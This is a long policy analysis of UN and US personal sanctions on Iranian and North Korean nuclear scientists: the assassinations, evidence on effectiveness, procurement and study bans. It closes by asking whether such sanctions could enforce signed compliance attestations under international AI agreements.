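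### Attacks on Iranian scientists

A few of the people on the list faced a risk of being killed, as well as limits on their travel. The Iran Primer records five scientists killed between 2010 and 2020 and a 2010 attack that injured Abbasi-Davani. The next table adds his death in 2025 and shows who was on the UN list.

| Date | Person | Work | On the UN list at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Ali Mohammadi | Physics professor in Tehran | No |
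| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineering professor in Tehran | No |
| 29 November 2010 | Abbasi-Davani, injured | Defense ministry adviser and physicist | Yes |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer at a security research facility | No |
| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Supervisor at Natanz | No |
| 27 November 2020 | Fakhrizadeh | Head of SPND | Yes |
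| June 2025 | Abbasi-Davani | Former head of the AEOI | No; listed until October 2023 |

Iran blamed Israel for the attacks up to 2020 and sometimes accused the United States as well. Iranian officials sometimes disagreed about what the victims had done. A deputy interior minister denied that Rezaeinejad worked in the nuclear program, while a foreign official and a former UN inspector said he had been working on switches for setting off a nuclear warhead. Israel had not claimed responsibility, although a senior American official told CNN that Israel was behind Fakhrizadeh's death.

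Fakhrizadeh died in a roadside attack about 40 miles east of Tehran. The defense ministry first said there were several gunmen, but the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council later said the attackers had used remote-controlled equipment.

In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran. Israeli strikes killed Abbasi-Davani during the twelve-day war, according to Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani*. The Israeli military also named Akbar Motallebizadeh, Sa'id Borji and Mansur Asgari among the dead, three of the fourteen people the United States had designated in connection with SPND in March 2019. Later in the war an Israeli strike killed Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an SPND official the State Department had designated six weeks earlier.

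Foreign attacks also killed two generals on the UN's Iran list. An American drone strike killed Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020, and an Israeli strike killed Mohammad Reza Zahedi, the former commander of the Guards' ground forces, in Damascus in April 2024.

Sanctions authorities did not update their lists to reflect deaths. Snapback put Fakhrizadeh back on the UN list nearly five years after he died, and the EU restored his designation the next day, according to Iran Watch's *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh*. Abbasi-Davani's listing returned about three months after his death. The Cayman Islands' financial regulator then circulated a British notice that still described him as a member of parliament (CIMA, 2025). These listings can no longer influence the men, but they could delay their heirs in claiming any money held abroad.

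### Whether naming scientists made them targets

Iranian officials have long argued that international bodies put scientists in danger by publishing their names. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reports that Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, wrote to the agency's director in November 2011 that releasing names "has made them targets for assassination". Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language broadcaster in Amsterdam, reports that Ahmadinejad made the same accusation. Abbasi-Davani, who had survived an attack, accused the agency in 2012 of making information about nuclear sites available to saboteurs.

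These complaints were about the IAEA and its reports, but the argument applies equally to a sanctions list, which publishes a person's name and job. Fakhrizadeh's case gives it some support. The Iran Primer notes that few people even in Iran knew his name until the UN sanctioned him in 2007 and the United States in 2008. Someone looking for a leading weapons scientist could have found him on a public list.

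The UN list probably did not guide the attacks. None of the four scientists killed between 2010 and 2012 was on it. The attackers passed over the Natanz managers on the public list and killed a Natanz supervisor whom the Council had never named. Soltanieh's complaint has a similar weakness, because Ali Mohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad were killed before the IAEA published the report he objected to.

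Attacks on listed scientists were more closely tied to their suspected work than to their being listed. Of the 22 listed nuclear personnel, only Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani, the two suspected weapons researchers who stayed on the list in 2016, are known to have been killed in foreign attacks up to June 2025. The other 20 were publicly named too, which suggests that publicity was not the main danger.

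The American designations overlap more with the later deaths. Three of the fourteen people designated in 2019 died in the 2025 strikes, a far higher share than random selection from SPND's staff would have produced. But the United States and Israel were both looking for senior people with weapons expertise, so they would have picked many of the same names independently. Israel also contributed information to the American list, since some of the 2019 names came from the nuclear archive its agents had taken from Tehran in 2018.

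Foreign intelligence services knew Fakhrizadeh well when the Iranian public did not, according to Tehran Bureau. His name had appeared in an Iranian news report in 2001 and in company records in 2003, years before his listing. The IAEA named him again in its 2015 assessment of Iran's past weapons work, according to Middle East Eye's *Who is Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the Iranian scientist killed in Tehran?* In 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told a television audience to "remember that name".

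An assassin also needs to know where a person lives and when he travels. The UN entry for Fakhrizadeh has no address or birth date. A video of unclear origin, posted on YouTube around 2014, named his sons and said he owned a villa in Absard. He was on his way there when he was killed. Informants may have supplied similar details about other scientists. In October 2017 Iran sentenced a man to death for allegedly giving Israel's Mossad information about 30 people in research, military and nuclear work, including Ali Mohammadi and Shahriari.

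Israel therefore probably did not need a sanctions list to find any of these men. A list could still help an attacker with fewer resources, or make an attack easier to defend in public because the UN had already linked the victim to a weapons program. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a scientist who finds his name on the list cannot rule them out, and the fear harms him even if nobody attacks him.

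Banks also need different details from the ones an attacker needs most. Passport numbers and birth dates help a bank identify a customer but do little to help an attacker find him. Only one of the 43 entries gives an address, that of the chairman of Bank Sepah.

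## Whether the weapons programs were slowed or changed

Iran enriched uranium on an industrial scale and North Korea tested nuclear weapons while their scientists were under UN sanctions, so the sanctions did not stop either program. They may still have delayed some of the work or helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A sanctioned engineer's promotion does not show whether his program moved faster or slower than it would have without the sanctions.

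### Evidence for each aim

Coercion is the easiest aim to check in Iran's case, because the Security Council stated what it wanted. The Arms Control Association describes the suspension of enrichment as the central demand of all six resolutions from 2006 to 2010. The Council first made that demand in July 2006, without imposing sanctions, and gave Iran until 31 August to comply. It began listing people that December. If the listings coerced Iran, there should be a suspension and some sign that the treatment of the listed people affected the decision.

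Sanctions can constrain a program without stopping it, so evidence of constraint has to come from costs and delays, such as a canceled order, a broker who charges more, or a workshop that waits months for a part. Sanctions that work as a signal should affect other people and governments. A foreign university might end a partnership with a listed scientist, or a third country might decide that a weapons program would bring too much trouble.

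For all three aims, measuring the effect of a personal penalty requires knowing how the program would have developed without it, which nobody can observe. The sanctions on people also never operated alone. Over the same years Iran faced export bans, an oil embargo, banking restrictions, sabotage, the killing of scientists, negotiations and finally war.

In May 2025 the United States sanctioned three Iranian officials to slow SPND's nuclear weapons research. Israel attacked Iran 32 days later and killed one of the three. If SPND's work slowed that summer, nobody could separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of the bombing.

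UN sanctions in general have the same problem. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, found that military force accompanied sanctions in 55% of the episodes he studied.

### The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's study

The consortium's database is the most thorough attempt to score UN sanctions. It covers every targeted UN sanctions regime from 1991 to 2014, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, which published it. The researchers divided 23 country regimes into 63 episodes and recorded about 290 variables for each. A new episode generally starts when the Council passes a resolution that changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions, so the researchers can treat the Iran sanctions of 2006 and 2010 as separate cases. They left out periods of comprehensive sanctions.

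For each aim, the researchers gave an episode two scores. One rates the outcome from 1 to 5. The codebook of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) defines the scale roughly as follows:

| Score | Coercion | Constraint | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant change in behavior | No visible effect | No norm stated, or the target gains legitimacy |
| 2 | Talks, or delaying tactics | A nuisance the target can manage | Norm poorly stated, little stigma |
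| 3 | Significant concessions | Slightly higher costs, some delay | Norm stated, some stigma |
| 4 | Most of the Council's aims met | Higher costs, minor changes of strategy | Norm stated, strong stigma |
| 5 | All the main aims met | Much higher costs, changed strategy | Norm clearly stated, target fully stigmatized or isolated |

The other score rates how much UN sanctions contributed to that outcome, from 0 to 5. A 0 means that they made matters worse, a 2 that other measures mattered more, a 3 that sanctions reinforced other measures, and a 5 that they were the most important single factor. The researchers then combined the two scores:

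- effective: outcome of 4 or 5, and contribution of at least 3
- mixed: outcome of 3, and contribution of at least 3
- ineffective: everything else

Even if a target met every demand, the sanctions would still count as ineffective if the researchers thought that diplomacy or force was the main reason it complied.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk report success rates under this rule of 10% for coercion and 27% each for constraint and signaling. Biersteker puts the average across the three aims at about 22%. He notes that the success rate is about one third in most large comparative studies, which also include comprehensive and unilateral sanctions.

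The researchers also found side effects in 91% of episodes. Corruption and crime increased in 69%, and authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54%. The codebook includes a variable for whether sanctions raised a listed person's standing, as one might expect for a scientist whose country is proud of his work.

### What the study says about Iran and North Korea

Only six or so of the episodes, all from two countries, were mainly about nuclear proliferation, and that is too few for a meaningful success rate. The database also ends before the most important events. It has no episode for the 2015 deal, and the Council and its committee listed 68 of the 80 North Koreans and their associates after 2015.

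Researchers can still apply the consortium's scale to these cases. Until late 2013 Iran kept enriching uranium but took part in talks, which would earn a coercion score of 1 or 2 and a verdict of "ineffective". North Korea, which had tested three nuclear devices by then, would score no higher. The 2015 deal is harder to score. Iran made large concessions but never suspended enrichment, so a researcher could reasonably choose 3 or 4. If UN sanctions only reinforced other measures, a score of 3 would give a verdict of "mixed" and a score of 4 a verdict of "effective".

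The consortium's researchers did see some value in the Iran sanctions. Biersteker wrote in January 2015 that many people credited the promise of suspending sanctions with an important role in the 2013 and 2014 nuclear talks. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that European sanctions helped dissuade allies from using force against Iran. Neither point is specific to sanctions on individuals. A government can promise to suspend an oil embargo as easily as a travel ban, and suspending the embargo is worth far more to the other side.

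### How far to trust the scores

The contribution score is the weakest part of the method, because it depends on a researcher's opinion of what would have happened without the sanctions. An older dispute shows how much such opinions can differ. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined a well-known database in which 40 of 115 cases counted as successes, and accepted five of the 40. In most of the others, he thought that force had decided the outcome, the target had not really conceded, or the case was not one of economic sanctions.

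The consortium's figures have also changed. In its preliminary 2012 count, it rated constraint effective in 42% of 56 episodes (about 23). It later rated constraint effective in 27% of 63 episodes (about 17). If both percentages cover all the episodes, at least six must have lost their effective rating, because adding seven episodes could not have reduced the number of successes. The researchers may have had good reasons for the changes, but a result that changes this much on review is at best a rough guide.

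A more basic objection is that signaling, one of the two aims with higher success rates, starts with an advantage because almost any Council resolution states a norm. Daniel Drezner argued in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011) that targeted sanctions had reduced harm to civilians and political trouble for the governments imposing them, but that no systematic evidence showed they won more concessions. The consortium's 10% success rate for coercion fits that view.

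The database may also understate what sanctions achieve, since it includes only sanctions that the Council imposed, not threats that succeeded without them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threats work better than sanctions themselves. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s the prospect of American sanctions had kept countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs. The countries that ended up under sanctions were those with little to lose from them. Miller studied sanctions on states, but his reasoning also applies to an engineer with no foreign bank account, who has little to lose from an asset freeze.

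Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) presented the data to other researchers in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate. That would still not isolate the effect of personal sanctions, which were part of 73% of the episodes, because the Council imposed at least three types of measure at once on average.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2019 that American agencies studied how sanctions affected their targets but not whether the sanctions achieved wider policy goals. Officials said it was difficult to separate the effects of sanctions from other influences and that the goals kept changing.

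### Iran's enrichment beside the UN list

The table compares the growth of the sanctions list with the growth of Iran's nuclear program. The program figures come from the IAEA's quarterly report each November and are rounded. The uranium column gives the total low-enriched uranium that Iran had produced, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

| November | People on the UN list | Centrifuges enriching at the main Natanz plant | Low-enriched uranium produced (kg) | Other pressure during the year |
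|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 27 | 3,000 | Under 100 | Trade bans, limits on state loans |
| 2008 | 40 | 3,800 | 630 | Wider trade bans |
| 2009 | 40 | 3,900 | 1,760 | Sabotage by computer worm |
| 2010 | 41 | 4,800 | 3,180 | Sabotage, US banking sanctions, one scientist killed |
| 2011 | 41 | 6,200 | 4,920 | Two scientists killed |
| 2012 | 43 | 9,200 | 7,610 | EU oil embargo, cut-off from bank messaging, one scientist killed |
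| 2013 | 43 | 8,800 | 10,360 | Collapse of oil income, new president |

Iran's yearly enrichment output rose throughout, from about 1,100 kg between the 2008 and 2009 reports to about 2,700 kg between the 2012 and 2013 reports. The listings did not lead Iran to suspend enrichment.

The best sign of a slowdown is that the number of working centrifuges in Iran barely changed from late 2008 to late 2009. Iran had installed more than 8,600 machines by November 2009, but more than half stood idle. The Council had listed thirteen more people in March 2008, mostly for technical work, so the timing is consistent with the listings having slowed the program. It is also consistent with several explanations that don't depend on listed engineers doing less work. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, broke down often, and export bans made foreign parts and materials scarce. The Stuxnet worm, which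 most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran may also have held back for political reasons.

The only large reduction came with the 2015 deal, under which Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, which is technically close to weapons grade.

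The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% is 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. The agency based this figure on inspections until shortly before the attack and an estimate for the period after them. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kg of such uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock would be enough for ten. France's ambassador gave the same number to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Arab News.

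Iran built up this stock after UN sanctions on its nuclear scientists had largely ended, but the program had also grown while all 43 people were on the list. The American withdrawal explains the change after 2018 much better than the lifting of the sanctions does.

Nobody can yet say whether restoring the list in September 2025 made any difference. There is no later stockpile figure to compare with 440.9 kg because the bombed sites are still closed to inspectors. Arab News reports that the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Council, as it had twenty years earlier, before the first sanctions.

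### North Korea's tests beside the UN list

North Korea has allowed no inspectors since 2009, so its tests are the best public measure of progress. The next table shows how many people were on the UN list on the day of each nuclear test. Estimates of each test's explosive power vary widely.

| Nuclear test | People on the UN list | Estimated power (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0 | Under 1 |
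| 25 May 2009 | 0 | 2 to 5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 9 | About 10 |
| 6 January 2016 | 12 | About 10 |
| 9 September 2016 | 28 | 10 to 20 |
| 3 September 2017 | 62 | Over 100 |

North Korea's nuclear tests became more powerful as the sanctions list grew, and the last three came within twenty months. The Council usually added names in response to a test or missile launch, so a more active program led to a longer list. Similarly, each new resolution on Iran followed another refusal to suspend enrichment. Simply correlating the number of names with the number of centrifuges or the size of explosions therefore makes the sanctions look less effective than they were.

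North Korea carried out no nuclear tests in the eight years after its 2017 test, and it launched no long-range missiles from December 2017 until 2022, while the UN Security Council's list of sanctioned individuals was at its longest. But the pause may have had other causes. In 2017 the Council also banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and in 2018 Kim Jong Un began meeting foreign leaders. He had also declared his nuclear force complete, so he may have felt less need to test. North Korea fired a record number of missiles in 2022, with all 80 people still on the list.

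At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, North Korea indicated which sanctions it most wanted lifted. Its foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said the country had asked for relief from the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that hurt the civilian economy and people's livelihoods. Those resolutions also contain most of the names on the sanctions list, but he did not mention travel bans or frozen accounts.

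### Buying parts through named agents

The effect of sanctions should be easiest to see in procurement, since a program that buys abroad needs traders and the traders need banks. The best-documented case is Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, who supplied metals and other materials to Iran's missile industry. The US Treasury sanctioned his main company in 2006 and Li in 2009. In April 2014, American prosecutors accused him of continuing to do business through front companies, with more than 165 payments in US dollars worth about $8.5 million. They also seized nearly $7 million that the companies held through American correspondent accounts.

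Li lost a significant amount of money, while no one has shown that the engineers at Natanz did. The Treasury designated eight more of his front companies, and he had to keep setting up new ones. But China, where he lived, did not hand him over, and his business survived for years after his designation. On the consortium's scale, this would be a constraint score of 2 or 3, between a nuisance and a slight increase in costs.

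North Korea may have adapted even better. For *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016), John Park and Jim Walsh interviewed former managers of North Korean state trading companies and concluded that sanctions had, on balance, improved the country's ability to buy what it needed. The companies moved more of their business into China and paid higher commissions to cover the added risk, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen. The interviewees had left North Korea and could not describe recent deals, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the state can afford the commissions.

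Suppose a program needs valves worth $100,000, and its usual broker loses his bank account. If another broker charges 30% more, the valves cost an extra $30,000, too little to affect a weapons program. If finding a replacement takes eight months and the plant has no spares, the delay could matter. How much a designation constrains a program depends on how long it takes to replace the broker. It is therefore worth designating a trader with rare contacts or technical knowledge, but probably not a shipping clerk.

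The UN's panel of experts on Iran judged in 2012 that sanctions were slowing the purchase of some critical items, although enrichment and other banned work continued. This was the most direct official evidence of constraint, but it covers all the sanctions together, and the ban on supplying the items probably did more than the asset freezes on individuals. Advanced centrifuges need carbon fiber and special steel, and a manufacturer can lawfully refuse to ship those to any Iranian buyer, whether or not that buyer is on a sanctions list.

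In May 2025, nearly twenty years after the first American designations, the State Department said Iran was still using "front companies and procurement agents" to obtain sensitive goods. Designations had raised the cost of this trade but had not stopped it.

### Study and scientific contact abroad

Iran's early nuclear specialists often trained abroad. Ali Akbar Salehi, who led the AEOI during the nuclear talks, earned his doctorate in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. In December 2006 the Council tried to limit such training by calling on states to prevent the "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in subjects that would help the sensitive nuclear and missile work, according to the Arms Control Association. Because the measure covered any Iranian national studying those subjects, not just listed individuals, it could reach students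 years before anyone would consider sanctioning them.

The Netherlands had particular reason to worry, since A.Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from there in the 1970s. It barred people with Iranian nationality from certain master's-level courses and from nuclear sites unless they obtained an exemption. A group of Iranian residents, some of them also Dutch citizens, sued the government. They won in the district court in The Hague in February 2010, in the appeal court in 2011, and in the Supreme Court in December 2012.

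The Dutch government argued that it was carrying out a Security Council resolution. The courts answered that the Council had let states choose how to prevent the teaching, so the government still had to respect the ban on discrimination under human rights treaties. It could treat Iranians differently only with a reasonable and objective justification. The courts did not accept that excluding all Iranians was necessary, because the Netherlands could have checked the risk from a particular student or course.

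Britain has taken a less sweeping approach since November 2007, requiring most foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to obtain a security clearance for their course. The United States took a broader approach in 2012, when Congress barred visas for Iranians who wanted to study for careers in Iran's nuclear or energy sector. For North Korea, the UN Security Council specified the restricted subjects in 2016, including advanced physics, nuclear engineering and aerospace engineering. Later that year it suspended most scientific cooperation with North Koreans.

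Limits on study abroad probably helped where a student wanted knowledge that no university at home could teach. But no published figures show how many future weapons scientists they stopped. By 2006 Iran had its own physics and engineering faculties, and the basic science was in textbooks. Any effect would also appear late. A student refused a place in Delft in 2008 might otherwise have been running a laboratory by 2020, so the loss of his work would not show up in the centrifuge counts for 2013.

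Travel bans on established scientists also do not stop foreign experts from coming to teach them. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Soviet-trained explosives specialist, worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, and the IAEA suspected that his expertise had helped Iran's weapons research. He said he had worked only on making tiny industrial diamonds. His Iranian colleagues could learn whatever he taught without travelling abroad. The Council's limits on teaching, rather than the travel bans, cover foreigners who give such training.

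Scientific isolation also makes diplomacy harder. Salehi, whom the Council never listed, settled many of the deal's technical terms with the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, who had been a physics professor at the university where Salehi had studied. They had not known each other there, but their shared training made the talks easier. A complete ban on study abroad would leave fewer people on the other side who could negotiate this way.

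### Recruitment

There is almost no evidence on whether sanctions kept people out of the programs. Useful evidence would include the number of applicants to SPND, the share of job offers young physicists declined, and the extra pay managers had to offer. Iran and North Korea publish none of this. The American estimate of up to 1,500 SPND staff is from 2019, and there is no comparable figure from before the sanctions or after the war.

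North Korea assigns many graduates to their jobs, so warning them that weapons work could rule out a career abroad would have little effect on recruitment. Iranian graduates have more choice, and many hope to emigrate, so sanctions could plausibly deter some of them. But since June 2025, anyone considering a job at SPND has had to worry about Israeli attacks more than visas. Even good recruitment data from now on would mostly reflect that fear rather than the effect of sanctions.

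### What brought about the 2015 deal

One argument for personal listings is that they were a first step toward the sanctions that hurt Iran's economy. Russia and China accepted the early Security Council resolutions partly because the measures were narrow, and a short list of officials was among the easiest things to agree on. Each resolution then prepared the way for the next. In the preamble to the June 2010 resolution, the Council noted a possible link between Iran's energy income and its nuclear work, and the EU and the United States used that statement to help justify their later measures against the oil industry.

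The sanctions also gave negotiators something to trade. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions which fail to change behavior can still create a new baseline, so that lifting them later looks like a reward. Iran obtained the removal of twenty people from the list in 2015, which suggests that it placed some value on their removal.

The evidence for economic sanctions is much stronger. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and the main international system for bank messages cut off many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and its currency lost most of its value against the dollar. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on improving the economy and relations abroad. The interim agreement followed in November.

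The timing of the interim agreement also fits what is known about sanctions in general. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, about 40% of successful attempts to change behavior succeed in the first year, and at least 60% of failures last more than three years. The agreement came almost seven years after the first listings but only sixteen months after the EU's oil embargo took full effect.

Under the interim agreement, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil income in installments and some relief for trade in petrochemicals, gold, cars and aircraft parts, but no scientist came off the UN list. Even the final deal of 2015 left 23 people under sanctions, including Fakhrizadeh. This suggests even more strongly that Iran's government did not care deeply about personal penalties, since it would otherwise probably have held out for the removal of more names.

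Economic pressure alone was not enough either. Before the interim agreement, American officials met Iranians secretly in Oman and indicated that the United States could accept limited enrichment in Iran, although the Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend it. Iran could then make concessions without giving up the program. After 2018, Washington combined severe oil and banking sanctions with new designations, including those of SPND staff, but Iran expanded its enrichment. Because the United States had left the earlier agreement, Iran had little reason to expect it to keep a new one.

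If the Council had passed the same resolutions without naming individuals, the oil embargo, the election and the American change of position could all have happened in much the same way. Personal listings may have helped a little by keeping the Council united in the early years, but travel bans on the managers of Natanz seem unlikely to have done more.

Recent diplomacy has also focused on issues larger than sanctions on individuals. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 that paused the fighting and gave them 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, but it expired on 17 August without one. According to Arab News, Washington has since revoked its waivers for Iranian oil exports, and the Strait of Hormuz remains effectively closed to international shipping.

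## Whether personal sanctions could back AI compliance attestations

An AI compliance attestation would be a signed statement by a named person that an AI developer is following specified rules. The signer would face a personal penalty if the statement were knowingly false. No international agreement requires such attestations yet. If governments agreed to limit or test the most powerful AI models, each would want evidence that the others' companies were complying. Signed statements would be easy to collect, and the threat of a travel ban and an asset freeze could give signers a reason to tell the truth.

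### What a signer would state

A useful attestation contains claims that someone can later show to be true or false, such as "From January to June the company trained no model with more than 10^26 operations, apart from the two it declared," rather than claims like "Our models are safe."

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from the *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. It would make large AI developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework would have to cover the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, outside assessment, the response to serious incidents, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An independent auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. A manager could sign a statement that the company had run the tests it promised,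 and an auditor could find out whether that was true.

Other parts of the bill would make poor attestations. Its standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks, which honest people can disagree about. Attestations also work poorly for things that no signer knows. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers have difficulty verifying many properties of their own models. It describes other things as more realistic to check: the number and location of AI chips, the origin of training data and whether a company followed its declared safety procedures.

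Who should sign an attestation depends on what it states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists which employees would know about which violation. The first two columns of the table condense that list, and the third gives possible signers.

| Statement | Who would know if it was false | Possible signer |
|---|---|---|
| The company described its declared training runs and test results accurately | Researchers and engineers on the project, and the executives who ordered the deception | Head of training or of safety testing |
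| It declared all large-scale use of its known data centers | Staff of the hidden project and managers of the computing clusters | Head of computing |
| It has no undeclared data centers | Builders, maintenance crews, suppliers, and finance and procurement staff | Chief executive or finance chief |

American company law has a close precedent. Since 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers of companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to certify their companies' accounts, and willfully certifying false ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. The threat works because American courts can prosecute the signers. A government that had ordered a violation of an AI agreement would not prosecute the person who covered it up, so any penalty would have to come from abroad.

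### Proposals that rely on staff

Several recent proposals use a developer's employees to check compliance, mostly as witnesses. A brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board comes closest to proposing attestation. It lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, so that employees can "credibly attest to their employers' claims". The brief does not explain why a rival government should believe an employee, and a personal penalty for lying is one possible answer.

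Baker and colleagues worked out the most detailed scheme. Three of their six layers of verification depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. A developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. There, an employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about her work, and tell the inspectors privately if they were false. Every visit could last the same amount of time so that the employer could not identify the informants. The visit would also be a good time to collect signatures, because someone who has just read a declaration cannot easily claim later that she did not know its contents.

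Staff checks could also start early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews on neutral ground as feasible within a year. The UN board's experts gave estimates ranging from two years to never for verification built into hardware.

Two draft treaties also depend on insiders to report violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China each run their own verification, and it notes that AI whistleblowers may not qualify as persecuted people without a further agreement. The other draft, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Its Article X expressly protects people who report the "falsification of declarations". Under Article IX,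 each country would punish its own researchers for doing banned work, which is reasonable if a researcher acted alone but not if the government wanted the work done.

A government can weaken all these schemes by limiting what inspectors hear. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable whistleblowing and interviews would be, because a violator could use a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. Large AI projects have so far needed many people. Published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But those numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

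*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a developer uses computation to prove that it ran agreed code on its private data without revealing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated one version. Harack considers existing technology good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by a great power. Such a proof would be much better evidence of compliance than a signature, but it would not establish who at the company knew that a statement was false, as a personal penalty requires.

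### How signing differs from holding a post

The Security Council listed most of the Iranian scientists for their role in a program. None had signed a promise that the program was in compliance, so none was listed for breaking one. Their cases are therefore only indirect evidence about people who would sign attestations.

A signer is in one respect easier to influence than a weapons scientist, because she can avoid the foreign penalty by refusing to sign a false statement. The construction manager at Natanz could not suspend enrichment, whatever the Council did to him. Governments may also find it easier to agree to sanction someone for a specific act than for holding a role, as the 1737 Committee did when it listed the two Qods Force men.

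It is much easier to prove that someone held a role than that they lied. The UN Security Council could list the manager of Natanz because of his position. To punish a false attestation, investigators have to show that the statement was untrue and that the signer knew it.

A government that wants a weapons program or a secret AI project can reward the people who work on it. Iran promoted several people after the Council listed them, and a government could also promote a manager who signed a false attestation that served its interests.

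### What AI staff could lose abroad

An AI researcher probably has more to lose abroad than a centrifuge engineer. She may have studied in another country, own shares traded in New York or Hong Kong, present her work at international conferences, have a brother in California and hope to work for a foreign company. An asset freeze could block her access to the shares and would probably deter foreign companies from hiring her, since they could not legally pay her. A travel ban could keep her from attending conferences abroad and visiting her brother, though he could still visit her.

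Her government can reduce that loss by compensating her or by restricting her travel before any sanctions do. China has begun to do the latter. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, describes a requirement that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get official approval before traveling abroad. The authorities choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. China had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies.

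In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits affect. Separate, public rules that took effect on 15 September allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) places the rules in the context of a technology race in which China and the United States accuse each other of stealing AI capabilities.

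These limits weaken a foreign travel ban. A researcher who already needs permission for every trip loses less when other countries refuse her entry. The Bloomberg reports suggest that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If the most internationally minded leave, the engineers left to sign attestations will be the ones who care least about travel. A government that controls a family's travel can also restrict it to punish someone who refuses to sign.

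The same clause could put much less pressure on American signers than on Chinese ones. Secondary sanctions extend the effect of American designations far beyond US borders, whereas a Chinese designation of an executive in San Francisco would affect little except property and business in China. A UN listing would formally require American banks to freeze the executive's accounts, but the US government would be reluctant to do this to its own citizen, and a court would probably want to see the evidence.

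### Visa bans in technology disputes

Governments already use visa bans in disputes over technology. Dawn's *Uproar in EU over US sanctions against anti-hate campaigners* reports that in December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, and accused them of pressing American social media platforms into censorship. France, Germany, Spain and the European Commission condemned the decision, and Breton called it a "witch hunt".

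The ban came days after the Commission fined X about €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action* (Jahangir, 2026). Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, whose organization HateAid reports illegal content to platforms under that law, told members of the European Parliament that the sanctions were "a message to you". She said HateAid was also preparing to lose bank accounts and digital services, almost all of which European organizations get from American companies.

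The five had not lied to the US government, so the case differs from a false attestation, but it shows how a personal penalty looks when the accusing government is also the judge. Europeans saw the penalty as retaliation for a fine and rallied behind the five. If Washington accused a Chinese manager of signing a false statement about an AI model, Beijing would probably react the same way, and many other governments would not know whom to believe.

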